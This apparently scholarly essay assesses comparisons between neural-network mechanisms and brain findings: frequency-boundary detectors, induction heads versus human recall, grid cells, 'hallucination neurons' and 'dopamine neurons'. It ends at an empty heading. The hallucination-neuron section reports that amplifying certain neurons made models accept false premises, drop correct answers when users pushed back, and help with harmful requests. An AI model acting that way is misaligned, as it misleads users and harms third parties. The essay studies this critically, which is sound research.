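Some comparisons between networks and brains rest on a computation described in enough detail that other researchers can check it against recordings from animals, data on human behaviour or thousands of retrained networks. The best-known examples concern vision, memory for lists of words, and navigation.

### High-low frequency detectors

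In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) described fifteen neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond where a finely patterned area (high spatial frequency) meets a coarse or blurred one (low spatial frequency). One example is the boundary between a hummingbird's head feathers and an out-of-focus background. A "neuron" here is a unit that applies the same weights at every position in the image.

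Each detector gets its input mainly from two groups of units in earlier layers, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse ones. In simplified form, a detector for fine detail on the left computes

*a* = *f*(*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *l*₂ − *l*₁),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the amounts of fine pattern on the left and right, *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the amounts of coarse pattern, and *f* replaces negative totals with zero. Feathers on the left and blur on the right give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, and the reverse of the first arrangement gives −2, which *f* turns into 0. The other detectors combine the same two groups at other angles, and together they cover every direction.

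Several kinds of evidence support this description. Schubert and colleagues generated images that activated each unit strongly, looked at the photographs that activated it most, and measured its response to artificial patterns that varied in angle and in the ratio of the two frequencies. They also traced the circuit in the weights. They found similar detectors, built in the same way and at about the same relative depth, in networks with other designs. In InceptionV1, the detectors seem to contribute mainly to units in the next layer that detect object boundaries, although this conclusion comes from the weights and not from ablation.

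Biologists knew of curve detectors in animals before researchers found them in networks, but nobody had expected units that detect changes in frequency. Schubert and colleagues suggested that natural vision might use these changes too.

### The same contrast in mouse cortex

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in 2023) reports a similar response in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The team wanted to know how much an image can change while a cell keeps responding strongly. Testing every possible image on a living animal would take far too long, so they searched mostly in a model.

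On the first day, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of cells with calcium imaging, in which active cells glow more brightly. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict each cell's response to any image. They then used it to generate the image predicted to excite a given cell most. They also generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the maximum response. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same cells.

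Across 500 cells in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction. Two kinds of control image were closer to the best image pixel by pixel, but produced responses only 55% and 63% as strong as those to the varied images. The cells therefore tolerated particular kinds of change, not just any small change.

For many cells, the varied images had the same pattern in one part and different pieces of a single texture in the other. When Ding and colleagues generated new images with this two-part structure, the cells responded 86% as strongly as they had to the originals, compared with 31% for images made entirely of texture. Like the network's detectors, about 77% of the cells preferred finer patterns in the texture part than in the fixed part.

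The team also gave the model images in which two areas with different stripes met along the outline of a bird. For 99.1% of 1,200 cells, the image that most excited the cell contained such a boundary. For comparison, the researchers simulated the textbook "simple" and "complex" cells of the visual cortex, most of which preferred uniform stripes. This is a useful null model because it shows that the procedure does not find a preference for boundaries in every kind of cell. But the researchers ran the boundary test only in the model. Andreas Tolias, a senior member of the team, said in a University of Göttingen press release that the classic cells respond to edges defined by brightness, while the two-part cells respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency.

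### A match found afterwards

The network finding did not guide the mouse experiment, at least as the team describes it. The researchers searched for any changes a cell would tolerate, and they say they formed the hypothesis about frequency boundaries from the mouse data. They compare the result with high-low frequency detectors only in the discussion. They did take their method of generating varied images from work on artificial networks, and members of the team had earlier helped to develop it for studying units in such networks.

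The match is less impressive as a successful prediction because the team was not looking for the detectors. But that also makes it unlikely that the team designed its experiment to find them, which counts in the match's favor. Schubert and colleagues had published their suggestion about natural vision two years before the preprint, and it could have been wrong, but it was vague and did not specify an animal, a brain area or how common such cells would be.

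The comparison has direct support only in how the network units and mouse cells respond. Both prefer different frequencies on the two sides of a boundary. But the mouse cells also tolerate shifts of the texture on one side and need a particular pattern on the other, and nobody had described that combination in the network's units. Ding and colleagues' procedure would work on InceptionV1, so researchers could easily check whether its units share this combination.

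The circuit in InceptionV1 leads to a more specific prediction about the brain, which is that a two-part cell gets its input from two separate groups of cells, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a microscopic reconstruction of its cortex. They found that cells tend to send signals to cells that tolerate more variation, but this finding is based on only 19 sending cells and doesn't test the prediction. They hope to study how several inputs shape one two-part cell once researchers have traced more of the connections. It is also unknown whether mice use these cells to separate objects from backgrounds, because the team did not silence the cells and test the animals' vision.

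The team's claims have become more modest. An earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems. The 2026 abstract does not mention artificial vision systems, and the discussion says only that both kinds of system may share the feature. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a computational mechanism from AI was "recently rediscovered in the brains of mice", apparently referring to this work. "Rediscovered" is fair, but "mechanism" is too strong until someone traces the inputs to the mouse cells.

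### How an induction head works

The invented "hippocampus head" that copied "Velloo" has a real counterpart called an induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given "cat table lamp cat", it raises the probability that "table" comes next. Its name is not a brain term, and the comparison with human memory came later.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. In the best-known version, they work as follows:

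1. At each position, a head in an earlier layer copies in the identity of the previous word. The position of "table" now carries the information "preceded by cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current word with this information at every earlier position. The best match is the position of "table".
3. The induction head copies "table" from there into the residual stream at the second "cat", which makes "table" a more likely next word.

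A second version produces the same result using positions. At the second "cat", an earlier head matches the word to the first "cat" and copies that first word's position, 1. The induction head then attends to the next position, 2, and copies the word there. Both versions work on made-up words and random lists because they depend only on what has already appeared in the text.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that induction heads appear in models of various sizes and tend to emerge at similar stages of training. He also tracked heads that attend to the previous word, which the first version requires. In 36 small Pythia models of four sizes, trained from different random starting points, these previous-word heads typically emerged after about two billion tokens of text. Their location in the network varied much more than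 their timing. Trott measured where these heads attend, which is not enough to show what they do with the information.

### The comparison with human recall

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. They tend to follow one word with another from nearby in the list, and they move forwards more often than backwards. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a mathematical model of human memory, explains both habits with a mental context that changes gradually as each word appears:

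***t**ᵢ* = *ρ**t**ᵢ*₋₁ + *β**c**ᵢ*

Here ***t**ᵢ* is the context after word *i*, ***c**ᵢ* is what that word adds, *β* sets how fast the context changes, and *ρ* keeps the length of ***t**ᵢ* constant. In a simple case where each word adds something entirely new, *β* = 0.7 gives *ρ* = √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71. After three words, the third word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the second 0.50 and the first 0.36.

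The model links each word to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours, so a neighbour often comes next. That neighbour is more often a later word than an earlier one, because a word becomes part of the context for later words but not for earlier ones.

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) show that these steps have the same form as the second version of an induction head. CMR retrieves a context by comparing the current word with each stored word and adding up the stored words' contexts, weighted by similarity, as a simple attention head would. It then compares the retrieved context with each stored context and adds up the associated words, as a second head would. This is a match between relations, which Gentner's work on analogy treats as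 more informative than a shared attribute.

The team then tested real models, including GPT-2 small, several Pythia models and versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They fed each model 100 common words in random order and then repeated the list. At each word in the second copy, they measured how strongly a head attended to the same word in the first copy and to the five words on either side of it. They searched for the CMR settings that best reproduced the resulting curve.

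CMR fit the 20 strongest induction heads with an average mismatch of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of *β* were in a similar range to those for people. In Pythia, the heads' attention became more human-like early in training, as the model got better at predicting the repeated list.

| In the recall model or in people | In the attention heads | How well they match |
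|---|---|---|
| Nearby words tend to follow one another in recall | Attention is stronger to words near the earlier occurrence | Similar pattern |
| Forward moves are more common than backward ones | Attention is stronger to the words after it than before it | Similar pattern |
| *β*, the speed at which context changes | *β* fitted to the attention curve | Similar range |
| The probability of recalling a word next | The head's raw attention score | Different quantities, on different scales |
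| Context builds up word by word | Position information is available for the whole text at once | Known difference |
| Words retrieve contexts, which retrieve words | Two heads could carry out the same steps | Same mathematics, but not shown in large models |

A good fit to CMR is weaker evidence of human-like memory than it may seem. When *β* is 1, CMR recalls the list in perfect order, so even a head that only copies, with no human-like memory patterns, could fit it well. The fitted values below 1 are more informative because they reflect attention that spreads to neighbouring words. CMR can also fit some heads that attend mainly to the earlier copy of the current word and are not normally considered induction heads.

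Different circuits can also produce the same attention pattern. The first version of an induction head can attend to the same words as the second, although only the second corresponds closely to CMR. Li and colleagues accept that CMR may not describe the mechanism in larger transformers. This is another case of non-identifiability, so the claim of a shared mechanism is less secure than the claim of a similar attention pattern.

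### What the heads contribute

The team tested whether CMR-like heads matter in ordinary text by ablating the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Using 2,000 passages, they measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, an improvement that should be larger in a model that makes good use of earlier text. In most of the models, ablating the CMR-like heads reduced this improvement more than ablating random heads did, and the effect was especially clear in GPT-2 and Qwen.

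The heads therefore contribute to the model's use of earlier text. But ablation removes everything a head does, including exact copying, so it can't show that the human-like spread of attention is useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. A better test would leave a head's attention to the next word in place and remove only its attention to other neighbours.

The comparison with memory also predicts when this spread should help. According to the CMR account, links to several neighbours let people keep recalling words when the link to the next word is weak. If the spread helps a language model in the same way, removing it should hurt performance most when the next word in the first copy is missing or garbled. An ordinary description of copying gives no reason to expect that, so testing it would show whether the comparison with memory adds anything.

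Later work has weakened the broader claim that induction heads are what allow a model to learn a new task from examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". In 12 language models, ablating these task heads impaired learning from a few examples more than ablating the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the task heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

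Kerem Şahin and colleagues trained models without rewarding correct predictions that an induction head could have made (*In-Context Learning Without Copying*, 2025). These models copied much less than ordinary ones but did about as well on tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt.

These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' ablations, which measured something else. A model can predict text better by copying a name that appeared 300 words earlier, without learning a task. The results suggest that a model's equivalent of remembering a list is only one part of how it uses a prompt.

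The title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to a link with human episodic memory, but the experiments compare attention heads with CMR, a model of one laboratory task. CMR describes behaviour, and its connection to the hippocampus is a further hypothesis. The team's most ambitious proposal, that attention layers might correspond to the hippocampus and feedforward layers to the cortex, is speculative, and they appropriately put it in an appendix.

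### Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

In 2005, Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues reported that some cells in the rat entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at certain places. Each cell has many such places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor, so the cells became known as grid cells. In many theories, they help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration.

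Andrea Banino and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from one moment to the next, on a similar task in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018). The network received a simulated rat's speed and turns, and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, and head-direction cells, which track which way its head is facing. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity.

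The researchers then built the network into an agent that moved through virtual mazes. The agent could take shortcuts when new routes opened, and silencing the most grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing other units. The comparison with the brain led to a prediction about what the units were for, and the silencing experiment supported it. However, the grid-like patterns did not emerge when the researchers trained the network without dropout.

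Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how much such results depend on these kinds of choices in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying the networks' design and what they had to predict. Nearly all learned the task, but only about a tenth developed grid-like units, so learning the task is not enough to produce them.

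The most important choice was the shape of the simulated place cells that the network had to predict. Grids were much more likely when each place cell had a central area of excitation surrounded by a ring of inhibition. One can make this shape by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. If their widths are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and the two balance overall, the pattern contains waves of many lengths, and the strength of a wave with frequency *k* is

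*S*(*k*) = exp(−*σ*₁²*k*²/2) − exp(−*σ*₂²*k*²/2).

This is zero at *k* = 0 and strongest at

*k*² = 2 ln(*σ*₂²/*σ*₁²)/(*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²).

With widths of 20 and 40 cm, the strongest wave repeats about every 131 cm. Halving both widths halves this distance to about 65 cm. The training target already favours a particular spacing, and a grid can form when waves of that length combine in three directions. A single bell curve has no preferred length because its strength is greatest at *k* = 0.

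Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had in effect built the grids into their networks by choosing the training target, often after seeing which choices worked. When Schaeffer's team made the simulated place cells more realistic, with fields of varying size and number, the grids disappeared. Real grid cells also come in several groups with different spacings, which these networks generally failed to reproduce.

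### The reply

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). Three years earlier, members of the team had published a theory of which targets and constraints should produce triangular grids. They argued that Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this theory, because grids appeared reliably where the theory predicted them and did not appear elsewhere.

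They are right that the one-in-ten figure depends on which networks a team chooses to train. A team that trained only networks with the favourable settings could report a much higher proportion. A theory that correctly predicts both success and failure also explains more than a chance resemblance would. But the theory does not show that the favourable settings occur in the brain, which was the other half of the criticism.

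In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues used recordings of real place cells to test two of the main assumptions that Sorscher and colleagues' theory makes about these cells. They found evidence against both. If that holds up, the theory explains why certain networks develop grids, but the grids in animals probably have another origin.

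In *On Conformal Isometry of Grid Cells* (2025), Dehong Xu and colleagues trained a set of units so that a small step of a given length always changed their combined activity by the same amount, whatever the direction. They did this without training a network to predict place cells. Triangular grids emerged, and the team showed mathematically why that arrangement preserves distances especially well. This supports the idea that grids are useful for representing space, but gives less support to the claim that navigation training alone produces them, because the researchers had chosen preserving distances as the goal.

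Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that a mechanism found in a network can suggest experiments on the brain even if the brain works differently. For example, the dispute over grid cells in networks led researchers to check specific assumptions against recordings from animals. Banino and colleagues' term "grid-like" fairly describes the units they found. But thousands of networks learned to track position without developing grid cells, which conflicts with the stronger claim that networks develop them because they learn to navigate.

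## "Hallucination neurons"

Some researchers name units after something the whole model does. In AI, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's neurons (here, feedforward units) are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. They call these "hallucination-associated neurons", or H-Neurons.

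### How the team selected the neurons

The team asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and sampled ten answers per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without declining to answer. Another model marked the words that contained the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

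They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. A neuron's score is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the combined vector added by all the layer's neurons. The team trained a probe on these scores to distinguish the answer words of wrong answers from everything else. The probe used an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The H-Neurons are the neurons that kept positive weights.

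Across six models, hallucination neurons accounted for between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, or roughly nine out of 460,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes correctly classified 70–84% of new TriviaQA answers, compared with 56–68% for probes that used the same number of random neurons and 50% for guessing. They also did better than the random-neuron probes on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy ranged from 97% for the largest Llama model to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, where the random-neuron probe did better.

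The neurons therefore carry information about whether an answer is wrong. But questions that a model always gets wrong are probably harder and more obscure than ones it always gets right. The same selection method could pick out a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names, and calling it an "unfamiliar-name neuron" would suggest a quite different role.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues proposed that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models did four things:

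- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- adopted false information supplied in the prompt
- abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it
- helped with a harmful request.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. These are probably percentage points per unit of scaling, in which case raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. The increase was uneven, and in the smallest model, the tendency to abandon correct answers rose and then fell.

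The experiments are better evidence about compliance than about hallucination, since none of them measured how often the models gave false answers to ordinary factual questions. One of the four tests is also debatable as a measure of over-compliance, because the model is asked to answer from a passage containing false information and is marked correct when it does. The team does not describe scaling random neurons for comparison, so some of the change might come from disturbing the network in any way, rather than from scaling these particular neurons.

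Gao and colleagues also argue that the neurons originate in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, rather than in the later training that makes it follow instructions. They applied their probes unchanged to the models from before the later training, and the probes still performed well above chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. (AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.) The later training also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists by the end of pre-training. The team did not scale the neurons in the earlier models, so it is less clear that the neurons already affect compliance at that stage.

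### Five checks

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They kept the main steps but labelled whole responses instead of individual tokens. Detection replicated on all three sets of questions. Gemma's AUROC was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for a set of web searches. They say the first two results exceed the original performance, but they compare AUROC with the original paper's accuracy figures, which are on a different scale.

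They then applied five checks that they recommend for any claim to have localised a behaviour in a few neurons:

| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Do selected neurons closely track others outside the set? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron | 19 of 22 do |
| Does resampling the training data select the same neurons? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
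| Does a second form of regression rank the same neurons highest? | Less than half of the set | None to a quarter |
| Does suppressing them differ from suppressing random neurons in the same layers? | No clear difference | 47.2% accuracy against 48.2%, on TriviaQA |
| Do other datasets and models yield the same neurons? | Overlap near zero | Pairs of datasets share four, one and no neurons |

Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as rough guidelines and don't report how often a randomly chosen neuron has a partner with a correlation above 0.7. If most neurons do, the first result reflects how repetitive the network is, which would still make the selection hard to interpret.

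### Why the probe picks one neuron and drops its twin

A small example shows how an L1 probe can give different answers on nearly identical data. Suppose units A and B are both more active during wrong answers, and their activations have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In one sample, A has a correlation of 0.50 with wrong answers and B has one of 0.48. For simplicity, we can use ordinary regression on standardised values. The probe chooses weights that minimise

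½ × (mean squared error) + 0.2 × (|*w*_A| + |*w*_B|).

With A alone, the best weight is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The probe adds B only if B's covariance with the remaining error exceeds the penalty of 0.20. That covariance is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195, so B gets a weight of zero. If the two correlations swap in a second sample, the probe keeps B and drops A. A difference of 0.02 can easily arise by chance in a few hundred examples, and the two probes would predict wrong answers about equally well.

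An L2 penalty uses squared weights, so it is smaller when weight is split between similar units. If we replace the penalty with 0.1 × (*w*_A² + *w*_B²), the weights are 0.27 for A and 0.19 for B in the first sample, and the reverse in the second, so both units keep nonzero weights. This is why disagreement between L1 and L2 regression, the third check, suggests that the L1 probe selected among near-duplicate units.

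Statisticians have long known about this problem. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, noted that when predictors are highly correlated, the L1 method tends to select one of them arbitrarily. They combined the L1 and L2 penalties so that strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together.

The probe can still be useful despite this instability. In Gemma, a probe trained on the web-search questions detected wrong biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.81, even though separate probes for the two datasets had no selected neurons in common. The information that predicts errors can evidently be read from different sets of neurons.

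### What should happen when the neurons are switched off?

When Cavus and colleagues set the selected "hallucination neurons" to zero, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If the name were literally accurate, the model should have given fewer false answers without them. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall also occurred with neurons that had no special connection to hallucination. In the medical model, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

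Cavus and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. But their significance tests compare suppression with leaving the model alone, so they don't establish a difference from random neurons. They also did not test the model's other abilities, and suppression may have made it slightly worse at everything.

The name could still be partly right, because accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so if suppression turned false answers into "I don't know", accuracy would not change. But accuracy fell, so the model must have lost some correct answers. Counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would show whether suppression also reduced hallucination.

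Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect in three models. Setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the task was to classify the sentiment of a financial phrase or spot a vulnerability in code, so their experiment tested whether the neurons cause errors in general.

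A study of fake citations gives the name more support. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) selected separate neurons for errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (publication identifiers). Because L1 probes are unstable, they used an elastic net on 20 resamples and kept only neurons that it selected more than 60% of the time. No neuron met this threshold when they shuffled the labels. Suppressing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields.

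These results fit the name, but each condition covered only about 100 references, so a six-point improvement is about six references. The neurons were also less specific than their names imply. Suppressing the "year" neurons made years slightly less accurate but raised author accuracy to 23.2%, nearly as much as suppressing the "author" neurons did. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%. The team did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so this broad drop could come from disrupting the model generally.

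Chen and colleagues also write that Gao and colleagues showed that suppressing H-Neurons reduces errors on factual questions. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, and used TriviaQA accuracy under suppression only to help choose how many neurons to keep. We can't tell whether the name caused these specialists to misread the paper, but it encourages this kind of mistake.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

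Even if removing some neurons reduced hallucinations, this would not prove that hallucination is located in them. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a computer chip that engineers fully understand. They simulated an early processor with 3,510 transistors, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

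Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, and a game's need for a particular operation while it starts depends partly on incidental choices by its programmer, so a transistor that stopped only one of these games might well stop a fourth.

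The removal experiment correctly identified transistors that Donkey Kong needs, but it was a mistake to infer from this that they had a specialised function. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would be more informative if the chip were performing a single operation, such as the same calculation at every step. Researchers could do something similar with a language model by asking it to copy a name from the prompt instead of recalling one. If suppressing the H-Neurons impaired copying as much as recall, these neurons would probably have a more general role in producing names.

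Successful steering has the same limitation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that changing behaviour by editing a component doesn't show that the component is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steered them to make its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than steering random heads in the same way.

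They then trained the edits to be as effective as possible at each location. Editing 16 random heads now often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were enough on their own. The earlier comparison with random heads had seemed to support localisation only because the original edits suited the chosen heads better. Since edits work in so many places, success at one of them is little evidence that truthfulness is located there.

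### Can part of a model hallucinate?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to this kind of name on conceptual grounds. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they criticise neuroscientists for writing that the brain believes, decides or interprets, which are things a person does. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, define it as ascribing to parts of an animal psychological predicates that apply only to the whole animal. They add that it isn't strictly a fallacy, because it is a misused predicate rather than an argument, but that it leads to invalid arguments.

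In one of Bennett and Hacker's examples, the same neural activity might accompany a person signing a cheque, giving an autograph or witnessing a will, so the activity alone doesn't determine what the person has done. Hallucination also depends on circumstances. If a model says that a certain woman is the mayor of a town, the answer is correct if she holds the office but false if she lost an election last week. Every activation in the model is the same in both cases, so the activations alone don't determine whether the answer is correct.

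A neuron can contribute to false answers or be active when they are likely. Gao and colleagues' full term, "hallucination-associated neurons", means only that. They make a stronger claim when they write that the neurons "encode a general tendency" to put compliance ahead of factual accuracy. Complying with a request, like refusing one, involves much of the network. Craver also warns that words such as "encode" can hide a missing explanation. A more precise claim would specify what the neurons add to the residual stream and how later layers turn it into an answer.

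Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, reject Bennett and Hacker's objection because they think parts of a brain can behave enough like people for psychological words to apply to them. Others regard "the brain decides" as a figure of speech for what the person does. Bennett and Hacker reserve these words for living creatures and would presumably deny that even a whole language model can hallucinate in the ordinary sense, a standard too strict for most AI researchers. Even researchers who reject this standard can ask what a neuron does that justifies naming it after the model's behaviour.

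### Useful detectors under any name

The best defence of the H-Neurons is that they help to detect errors, whatever they are called. Detection doesn't require a unique set of neurons. If two neurons are near-duplicates, a detector can use either one. Reading a few activations also takes less compute than generating several answers and comparing them.

Careful selection of neurons may matter little for predicting errors. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on medical questions, and their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Probes that used 500 random neurons from the same layer came within 0.01 of these figures and did better than probes that used the whole layer. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50. This helps to explain why H-Neurons beat random neurons in Gao and colleagues' comparison,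 where both sets could be very small. Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by steering the neurons that best predicted them, but found no reliable way to do it.

How well a detector works also depends on the kind of task it is used for. Vaddi and Vaddi's probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained for, but 0.56 on other kinds. Some predictions reversed on new tasks. In one model, neurons that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers to moral questions. Cavus and colleagues trained probes on one set of factual questions and tested them on another, and got higher AUROCs, from 0.63 to 0.87, perhaps because those tasks were more alike.

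Even on familiar questions, the accuracy figures can make a detector seem more reliable than it would be in use. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. If a model gets one answer in five wrong, and a detector is right about 78% of the wrong answers and 78% of the correct ones, then out of 1,000 answers it would flag 156 of the 200 wrong ones and 176 of the 800 correct ones. More than half of its warnings would be false alarms. Such a detector may be good enough for choosing which answers to check against a source, but not for deleting answers automatically.

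## "Dopamine neurons"

Dopamine neurons are brain cells that release the chemical dopamine. According to a well-known theory, their activity signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that language models contain "dopamine neurons", which encode the same kind of difference, and "value neurons", which encode the expected reward. The paper calls the two together a reward subsystem.

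"Dopamine neurons" is better supported than most brain terms, because reward prediction error has an exact definition that applies to both language models and rats. The "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so each one may not be a separate functional part of the network.

### Value and prediction error

Both quantities come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the expected reward from that point on. When a language model solves a maths problem, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the value is roughly the probability that the model will succeed. One could estimate it by having the model finish the solution 100 times from the same point and counting the correct answers.

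The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much this expectation changes in one step:

*δₜ* = *rₜ* + *γV*(*sₜ*₊₁) − *V*(*sₜ*)

Here *rₜ* is any reward at that step, and *γ* discounts later rewards. In an earlier version of the paper, the team set *γ* to 0.99999, so we can treat it as 1.

Suppose a model has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, and at the start it would succeed in 30 of 100 attempts. It then writes that 7 leaves the same remainder as 2, and that 2⁴ = 16 leaves a remainder of 1. From there it would succeed in 80 of 100 attempts, so the TD error for this step is 0 + 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The next step, rewriting 2¹⁰⁰ as (2⁴)²⁵, is routine and raises the value only to 0.82, an error of 0.02. When the model gives the correct answer, 1, it receives a reward of 1 and the value of future reward is 0, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.82 = 0.18. The three errors add up to 0.70,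 the difference between the reward and the original expectation.

If the model had written 2⁴ = 8 instead, its chance of success might have fallen from 0.30 to 0.10, a TD error of −0.20. The TD error is therefore largest in magnitude at the steps that most change the chance of success, even if the model is still far from an answer.

### How the team found value neurons

To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to predict value from the residual stream of a single layer. They trained it with TD errors, adjusting each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual reward.

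They then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and removed up to 99% of them, starting with the lowest-ranked. The probe's AUROC stayed roughly the same. The team found this pattern in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and on coding and instruction-following tasks as well as maths. The highest-ranked coordinates are the value neurons. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model that the team used most, the residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, so the top 1% is about 36.

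A stable score shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict success, but the others may carry the same information. Sparse probes can also select different neurons each time, as happened with hallucination neurons. The value neurons seem more consistent. When the team compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, the two top 1% sets shared about 16 of their 36 coordinates, an overlap score of 0.28 against 0.005 expected by chance.

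The comparison also shows that much of the "reward subsystem" existed before reinforcement learning. The coordinates may therefore carry information useful for predicting text in general, such as a problem's difficulty.

### Two ways of finding dopamine neurons

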